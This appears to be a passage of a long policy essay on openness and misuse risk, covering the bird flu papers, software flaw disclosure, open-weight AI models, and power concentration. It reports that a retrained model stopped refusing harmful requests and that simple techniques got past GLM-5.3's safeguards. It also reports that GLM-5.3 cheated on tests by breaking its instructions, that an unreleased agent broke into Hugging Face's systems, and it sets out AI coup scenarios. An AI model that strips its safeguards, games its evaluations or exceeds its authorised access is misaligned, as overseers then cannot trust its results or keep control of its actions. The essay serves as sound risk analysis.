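Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, but he gives no count to support his figure. Many violent people want something that a global catastrophe would destroy, such as a ransom to spend or a country to govern. Those who do want mass death may lack the skill or patience to cause it.

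If only one person in 100 million were willing to attack, a random group of a million would have a 1 percent chance of including an attacker, compared with 63 percent at Bostrom's figure. But if a technology became easy enough for a billion people to use, about ten of them would be willing to attack even at the lower rate. The rarity of such people is reassuring only while access is limited or each attack does limited damage.

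Borders would rather reduce the number of people willing to use violence than build a surveillance state. But Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the danger from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a future technology would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of a range spanning three to six such steps, halving the number of attackers makes a difference in only about 5 to 10 percent of cases. This is a reason to doubt that small reductions in their number would help much, but not a reason to doubt that very large ones would.

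The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that surveillance could increase the number of would-be destroyers instead. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses hope in humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and who later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that a significant share of would-be destroyers turn against civilisation because of totalitarianism. Surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism could create more attackers, and the government would use them to justify still more surveillance.

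His main illustration is fictional, and he does not estimate how large the effect might be. If surveillance doubled the number of willing attackers but cut each one's chance of success a hundredfold, there would still be fifty times fewer successful attacks. The number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. But a clumsy system might only halve each attacker's chance of success, and if it also doubled the number of attackers, people would be no safer.

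## How much harm has open access been shown to cause?

Bostrom's easily made bomb is imaginary, but people have already openly released several technologies that could do serious damage, so we can look for the harm that followed. It is hard to tell how much of that harm would have happened anyway. For example, a burglar who learns to pick locks from a library book might otherwise have broken a window.

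### The marginal risk test

The harm that opening a technology adds to what people could already do is called its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it. They wrote about open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and alter, but the steps suit other technologies too:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
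2. Establish how much of this harm people can already cause without the open technology.
3. Establish what already protects against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Measure what openness adds to the existing risk, given the existing defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

How much harm an open technology appears to cause depends on what it is compared with. An open model that repeats facts about viruses from Wikipedia adds little to what someone can already find on the internet. If the open model is instead compared with a closed one, which people can use only through its developer, the added risk depends on how well the developer's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well.

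Fake sexual images of real people are the clearest case of added harm. People made them with Photoshop long before AI, and one earlier automated service on Telegram produced more than 100,000 images of women. But open image models let people with no skill make pictures of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable and the harm already demonstrated. They doubted that anyone could stop the models from spreading, and thought it more feasible to act against websites that distribute either the images or model versions built to make them.

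They reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to find flaws in software. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and as of early 2024 no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. However, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not much change the balance between attackers and defenders, and both assumptions matter for what happened in 2026.

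Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six may describe real harms, but they could not show that openness had increased them.

### How small additions accumulate

A developer can pass this test every time while the total risk keeps growing, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may release a model if it raises a certain attack's chance of success by no more than 5 percent over the best model already available. If the chance starts at 1 in 1,000, thirty releases that each use the full allowance raise it to about 1 in 230.

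Developers in both the United States and China accept this point. OpenAI researchers give the same warning in a study of their company's open model, discussed below. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to write, recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

A related problem is that researchers may justify publishing by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Two laboratories can each say this about the other, conclude that their own paper adds no risk, and both publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should disregard the argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. But if a rival really is about to publish, a laboratory that holds back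 gives up the benefits of publication without preventing any harm. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide for a government, which can make a rule for all developers, though it is reasonable for a developer that cannot influence the others.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

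Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012. The next month, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Board members also heard that the mutations might help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, and officials had found no practical way to give the details only to approved scientists. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

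Nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper. H5N1 has since spread widely among wild birds and, from 2024, among American dairy cattle, but it did so through natural evolution. Scientists check new samples for the published mutations, though it is hard to identify an outbreak that this prevented.

This record gives little basis for judging the marginal risk of publication. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. In 2012 few people outside established laboratories could have repeated the work, and nobody knows how many of them wanted to cause a pandemic. Reviewers and conference audiences also already had some of the information. The number of people in the zone grows as laboratory techniques get easier, so a paper that added almost no risk in 2012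 could add more today.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the worst known biological attack in the United States in recent decades. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who had access that the public did not, although a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Keeping papers secret also does not prevent laboratory accidents. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory a flu sample that it had accidentally contaminated with H5N1. But publication could raise the risk of accidents if it leads more laboratories to work with dangerous strains.

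### Software flaws

Publishing a flaw in a program shows attackers what to exploit, but it also pressures the program's seller to repair it. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues (2010) measured the effect on sellers using records from a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University and a commercial database. They found that disclosure made a seller nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

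If publishing a flaw raises a vendor's daily chance of releasing a repair from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, the average wait for users falls from 100 days to 40. Publication then reduces the total number of attacks before the repair, as long as the daily number stays less than 2.5 times its previous level.

In some cases, disclosing a software flaw leads to far more attacks. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) studied data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted about ten months on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times, though the secret attacks had usually hit only a few chosen targets, so a large multiple could start from a very small number. Disclosure exposed many more people to attack, although secrecy had not protected the original targets.

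Releasing a repair can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor repaired a flaw that had not been public, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined, so users who install such repairs late are at most risk just after release. Repairing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

These findings support a compromise that many security researchers have adopted. They tell the vendor about a flaw privately, then publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. The vendor knows it has a deadline, and most users can get a fix before attackers read about the flaw.

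Shevlane and Dafoe explain why the offence-defence balance favours openness more in software than in other fields. This balance is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a piece of knowledge. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of machines automatically. Hackers also find flaws easily, so keeping them secret offers little protection. A design for an enrichment centrifuge is much less useful to defenders because it does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

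One of their examples concerns Matt Blaze, who had shown how to defeat the government's access to the Clipper chip. In 2003 he published a weakness in locks that share a master key. Computer security researchers were used to such announcements, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The locksmiths had a point, because a software update can't fix a lock, and Blaze knew of no simple and complete remedy except giving up master keys.

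### Open-weight AI models

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble the locks. For example, criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which a software patch can't fix. The two tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

The first large alarm about an AI release came in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University soon published their own version. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of AI secrecy still cite the episode, but GPT-2 could do very little compared with later models.

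OpenAI tested a much more capable open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Since anyone can retrain such a model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version until it almost never refused harmful requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether a model retrained this way could reach the company's "High" danger level, and whether it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

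The retrained model stayed below that level. In biology, it did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and worse on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. In hacking, it never beat o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but did not substantially advance what open models could do.

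The study is unusually thorough because it measured what the model could do after an attacker modified it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and most tests used harmless questions in place of real attacks. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, compared small models trained with and without documents on biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. A richer attacker might succeed, since 300 million tokens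 is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in the original training. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's ability in biology. Filtering would also be harder for hacking than for biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program.

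### GLM-5.3 and the attacks of late 2026

In August 2025 even the retrained gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. A year later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. By the company's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave it to selected security partners and delayed the public release by about two weeks. Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead permanently require organisations to register before using their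 most capable hacking models.

Anthropic, whose closed Claude models compete with Z.ai's, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on software by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they added that defenders could use the model too.

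Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks but also broke its instructions, a kind of cheating that can inflate a model's scores. Anthropic's figures on safeguards matter less than its finding about capability, because Wallace and colleagues showed that a skilled attacker can train an open model to stop refusing altogether.

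Closed developers can delay the spread of a capability, but the delay is getting shorter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which could build similar attacks, only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 became public about five months later. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the American centre, found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier.

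In early autumn Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote that little had changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. By the end of October companies had disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and people were reporting more hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that the research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, but that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

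British officials saw a similar delay between new capabilities and visible harm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that vendors were finding and repairing flaws faster than ever, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting those flaws. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attacks' greater speed and lower cost largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to closed models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new kind of capability.

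This is good evidence that AI has increased attacks, but it does not show how much open models contributed. If GLM-5.3 had stayed closed, some attackers would have bought resold access, and others would have given up because of the price or the risk of losing their accounts. To measure the contribution of open models, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and what that attacker would have done without it. They would also need to count the attacks that failed because defenders had used the same open models to find flaws first.

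### What the absence of catastrophe can show

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to test some predictions about them. If someone predicts that an open model will double the number of successful attacks, the prediction can be proved wrong within a year or two. Many small attacks also give investigators some idea of how bad a large one might be. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026), which argues that free markets recover from disasters better than regulated ones, cites estimates of $0.54 billion to $62 billion for a catastrophic cyberattack. Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage. If those estimates are roughly right, a country could allow open access to a technology, see what happened and recover from a mistake. The estimates could be too low if AI lets attackers hit many organisations at once.

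An engineered pandemic is different. If publishing a paper creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, the average toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Yet the chance of no attack in the first fourteen years, about the time since the bird flu papers appeared, is 98.6 percent.

A clean record should still change people's minds somewhat. Suppose that in 2012 someone thought the papers were equally likely to carry no risk or a 2 percent yearly risk of an attack. After fourteen years without an attack, that person should lower the probability of the 2 percent risk from 50 percent to about 43 percent. If the alternative had been a 30 percent yearly risk, its probability should have fallen below 1 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk from the papers, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

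The record also reflects the precautions people took. Governments tightened their oversight of dangerous flu research after 2012, and AI developers trained most of their models to refuse harmful requests. If these measures helped, the lack of a catastrophe does not show that abandoning them would be safe. But if people who warn of catastrophe attribute every year without one to luck or precautions, no evidence could ever count against their warnings.

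Experiments can measure some of the steps towards a catastrophe before one happens. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from early 2024, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those results applied to the models of that time. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its closed models as "High" risk in biology, so researchers have to repeat such experiments as models improve. They also need to test practical laboratory work, because someone who finds the right information may still be unable to use it.

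## Does releasing AI models openly disperse power?

Many supporters of open AI models would accept some misuse if openness kept a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concluded that openness makes one developer less likely to monopolise advanced AI, but makes developers more likely to race recklessly to build it.

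### Bostrom on monopoly and racing

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. No developer is then likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits for itself. He quoted Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI."

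A close race is dangerous if making AI safe takes time. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build reliable controls after the rest of its system works. With a year's lead it could finish them and still be ahead, but with a month's lead it would fall behind a less careful rival. Having more rivals also raises the risk. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 36 percent with two rivals and 89 percent with ten.

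Musk hoped that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted that this would protect people, since competition within our own species did little to protect other human species. Openness might also lead developers to build on the same code, which could give all their systems the same flaw.

Openness could also change which groups become powerful. Once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and money can buy it. Governments and wealthy companies would then keep much of their influence. But if computing power is plentiful and the last step is a single clever idea, openness makes it more likely that a small group will gain control of the future. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers competes with ten groups of 100. If each must invent everything itself, and its chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size, the large laboratory wins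 91 percent of the time. If they all share their ideas and the chance is proportional to size, the large laboratory wins only half the time.

Bostrom thought openness was probably good in the near term, but he reached no overall conclusion about the long term. Openness can make the race between developers closer, which leaves less time for safety work, but it also lets outside researchers, who may be less biased than a developer's own staff, help with that work. He called his analysis tentative, and it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than data. It also applies only partly to open-weight models, because their developers often withhold the training code and data that would help rivals catch up.

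### Exclusive access and coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a few people could take power. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Hariri and Wingender's history of weapons suggested that tanks and aircraft had reduced the number of soldiers a ruler needed. AI that could fight, govern and work might reduce that number to almost none.

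Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to carry out such a coup. A head of state could deploy military AI that put his orders above the law, or an executive could build systems secretly loyal to her. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI better than any human expert at hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy. If everyone had equally good AI, others could discover and counter the group's plans. With exclusive access, the group might take over the army's robots before anyone else knew this was possible.

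They expect access to become more concentrated for several reasons. The cost of training the most advanced models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer organisations can afford it. Governments may merge the leading projects into one to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. AI may also start to do AI research, and the first company to automate that research could pull far ahead. Its executives could insist on unrestricted use of the best systems, and they would need fewer of the researchers who might object.

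Some of their own figures suggest that AI is also becoming more widely available. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $900 million in computing to train today would cost $100 million in two years. The number of groups training models near the frontier had also grown, from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. So control of the best models may become more concentrated while access to slightly older ones spreads. The argument about coups concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and no event has yet tested it.

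Davidson and colleagues accept that making every capability public would best prevent exclusive access, but they don't recommend it. They would keep military capabilities from the public and have several government bodies oversee them. They would give hacking capabilities first to people who secure critical systems, and would usually make strategic advice widely available. Most of this is controlled sharing, which a company can do without publishing a model's weights.

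Publishing weights would also do little about an army of robots that obeyed only the president, because citizens could not use their own models to override its orders. It could even help a president create such an army, because he could retrain an open model to stop refusing illegal orders, and its developer could not switch it off.

### The exchange of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the model's weights. According to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, it was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that in Moonshot's own tests it usually did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but not as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

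Parts of the Trump administration were again trying to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of American reporting. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration also considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

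On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by the chip maker Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The signatories argued on anti-monopoly grounds that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own, and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They warned that relying on a few closed models would give a few companies control of critical technology and create single points of failure. They granted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard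 to trace. But they wanted governments to avoid premature restrictions and to address unlawful copying of closed models with targeted laws.

Replying for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect firms like his from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

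Amodei was most worried that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression. He thought this danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security police. He therefore wanted to stop sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

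The signatories and Amodei disagreed most sharply over defence. The signatories argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models, and that many outside teams will find more flaws than one company can. Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers. His example was biology, where someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence could take years. The signatories discussed cyberattacks but not biological weapons, and Amodei did not answer their warning about depending on a few closed models.

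An incident that month gave the signatories some support. An unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, in its defence, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). One case cannot show that open models usually help defenders more than attackers, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn suggests that attackers gained too. Defenders can also get powerful models without open weights, as they did when Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview. But the developer then decides who counts as a defender, whereas Hugging Face needed nobody's approval to use GLM-5.2.

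Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, so free models help its main business, as Android helps Google's. It would lose sales under the export controls that Amodei wants. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its customers can switch to cheaper open ones. Controls on chips and distillation would also slow its Chinese competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei rejected the charge.

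However, commercial interest does not fully explain who signed. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, though both publish weaker open ones. According to Krywko, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote shortly before the company signed that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

### How far behind are open models, and who uses them?

An open model can weaken a closed developer's position only if it is good enough to replace that developer's model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on its combined measure of ability. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months. The gap in cyber abilities alone was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

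These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests that everyone has seen. If the correction applies to Epoch AI's measure, a four-month gap could be nearly eight months. The longer gap would matter little to a shop that wants help with its accounts, but it could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the newest tools.

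Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send each request to the model they choose. According to MIT Sloan, open models cost 87 percent less to run and, at release, achieved about 90 percent of closed models' performance. Closed models still processed nearly 80 percent of the tokens.

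By June 2026 this had reversed. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter that he could classify as open or closed. This is good evidence that customers will leave closed models when they can do so easily. It is weaker evidence about the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare and switch models, and it handled just under 1 percent of the market in Nagle and Yue's data. Tunguz's figure also excludes purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

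A share of tokens also differs from a share of revenue. In July 2026, Tunguz found that the median leading open model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper. Open models would have received about 66 percent of the spending on OpenRouter if all their tokens had sold for 15 percent less than closed models' tokens, but only about 18 percent if they had sold for 90 percent less. Closed developers could lose most of the traffic and still collect most of the money, which pays for research and, if anti-monopoly writers are right, for political influence.

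Some people choose open models for reasons other than price. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions, dating from March 2023 to January 2025, from a large online forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members valued privacy, freedom from censorship, and having a model that a company could not change or withdraw. The difficulty of setting up open models and the better performance of closed ones put others off. The members were enthusiasts, so most people would probably find these obstacles harder to overcome.

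This kind of control gives people more power even if they rarely use it. A company that has downloaded a good open model can refuse a price rise from its usual supplier. Clark used similar reasoning when he tested for monopoly by whether a rival could safely appear. But an open model becomes less useful as an alternative if nobody updates it. If a developer stops releasing open models while others keep improving closed ones, a four-month gap grows to sixteen months within a year.

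### Dissidents and the police

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that privacy matters most to people who could go to prison for what they ask an AI. In his November 2026 Journal of Democracy article, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he imagines a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and a government may demand them or a spy may steal them. Running an open model on her own laptop leaves no company with anything to hand over, and she doesn't need the bank card that closed services generally require.

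Gladstein's foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists. He describes tools they have made by giving instructions to AI, including apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate during government internet shutdowns. These examples show that small groups can do work that once required programmers, but not whether activists gained more than the governments they oppose.

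He concedes that running AI locally is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need. The strongest open models are far too large for a laptop. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. The dissident would have to run a weaker model or rent a computer, whose owner might be able to read her questions. She could at least choose a host in a country that her government cannot easily pressure.

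Running a model locally does not remove other dangers. The police can seize a laptop or plant spying software on it, and they can block the websites that distribute models. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Krywko that outsiders may not know what is in an open-weight model or whether it sends data back to its developer. A dissident can stop the model from sending data by disconnecting the computer from the internet, but may still not know what is in it.

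Open models give governments the same privacy they give dissidents. A police force that runs one on its own machines can use it to search intercepted messages, and no foreign company can refuse the work, report it or close the account. Amodei's point that openness is irrelevant to repression is sound for China, which can train its own models, but weaker for poorer dictatorships that cannot, because open weights could save them most of the cost. As with face recognition, such a government may also gain more than its critics, because it already has the cameras and files.

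Gladstein's best answer is that governments will have AI either way, so keeping models closed would deprive only their opponents. This is persuasive where a government can build or buy its own AI. But if a government depends on foreign companies that would refuse to serve it, keeping models closed could deny them to its police as well as to dissidents.

### Who controls the computing power?

Limited hardware constrains the whole AI industry, as well as a dissident whose laptop has too little memory. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) examined what people need to build and use large AI systems, and found that even the most open projects usually leased their computing power from large technology companies. Running a popular model can take more computing than training it. By one rough estimate the paper cites, a week of running ChatGPT took more computing than training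 the model behind it.

Free software can also strengthen the companies that own the hardware. Google designed TensorFlow, its free toolkit for building AI, to work well with its own chips, which it rents out. Nvidia's CUDA software, which developers used to train most AI models, works only on Nvidia's chips. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), the same three researchers again argued that discussions of open AI often overlook how concentrated the industry is. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a few organisations can provide the computing and other resources that turn published weights into a working service.

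Moonshot's experience supports this view. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run short of computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Moonshot could spread its model well beyond its own hardware, but it needed companies with large data centres to run it.

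Releasing a model openly weakens its developer, but customers benefit only if the chip market is competitive too. Suppose an answer costs $1 to produce and customers would pay up to $5. A company that alone controls a closed model can charge close to $5, while competition among hosts of an open model pushes the price towards $1. But if every host needs chips from one supplier, that supplier can raise its prices until hosting costs almost $5, and it then collects most of what the owner of a closed model would have earned.

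The market for AI chips was becoming somewhat more open. According to Feng, by the day after K3's release, the model could run on Alibaba's own chips, and engineers had adapted it to a computing platform that uses Huawei's. These alternatives reduce Nvidia's hold over people who run the model, but they also give more of the business to two very large Chinese companies that depend on the Chinese government's goodwill.

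Whoever controls chips can also influence which open models appear next. The United States has restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Chan said the laboratories talk about the shortage all the time. Moonshot has not disclosed what hardware it used to train K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had violated export controls by using Nvidia's chips, but neither company had publicly responded when *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* appeared. If the allegation is true, the controls can be evaded, and one of the strongest open models depended on hardware that the American government was trying to withhold.

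K3 weakens one part of the argument that Widder and colleagues made in 2023, that only a few large technology companies could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. Moonshot is younger and much less wealthy than its American rivals, yet it built a model that came close to theirs. But Moonshot could not serve all its customers alone, so the argument holds up better for running models than for building them.

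### Models that developers keep back

Developers can also stop publishing. In 2017 Bostrom gave OpenAI as an example of an organisation that had made openness part of its identity, but it now keeps its most capable models closed, as Google does. Bostrom noted that a developer could publish its early work and stop when AI becomes dangerous, which would avoid much of the risk of a race. But if a developer can stop at any time, nobody can rely on it to share the most powerful systems, which are the ones that could support a monopoly.

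Developers cannot withdraw model weights once they are published, so releasing them permanently disperses the abilities the model already has. Open release does much less to disperse abilities that exist only inside a laboratory. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it when their study came out in April 2025. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was also unreleased, so its abilities affected outsiders before outsiders could use them.

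Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones usually consider only the closed models that the public can use. If that lag is four months and laboratories use their models for three months before releasing them, open models are about seven months behind what the laboratories' own staff have. At the recent pace of progress, outsiders with open models might still be able to detect and resist much of what a laboratory could do with that lead.

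That would change if AI made research much faster. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years do at recent rates. A four-month lead would then matter as much as a three-year lead does now. An open model released four months later would still reach everyone, but by then the people with exclusive access might have used their lead to ensure nobody could challenge them.

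## May people be denied knowledge because others might misuse it?

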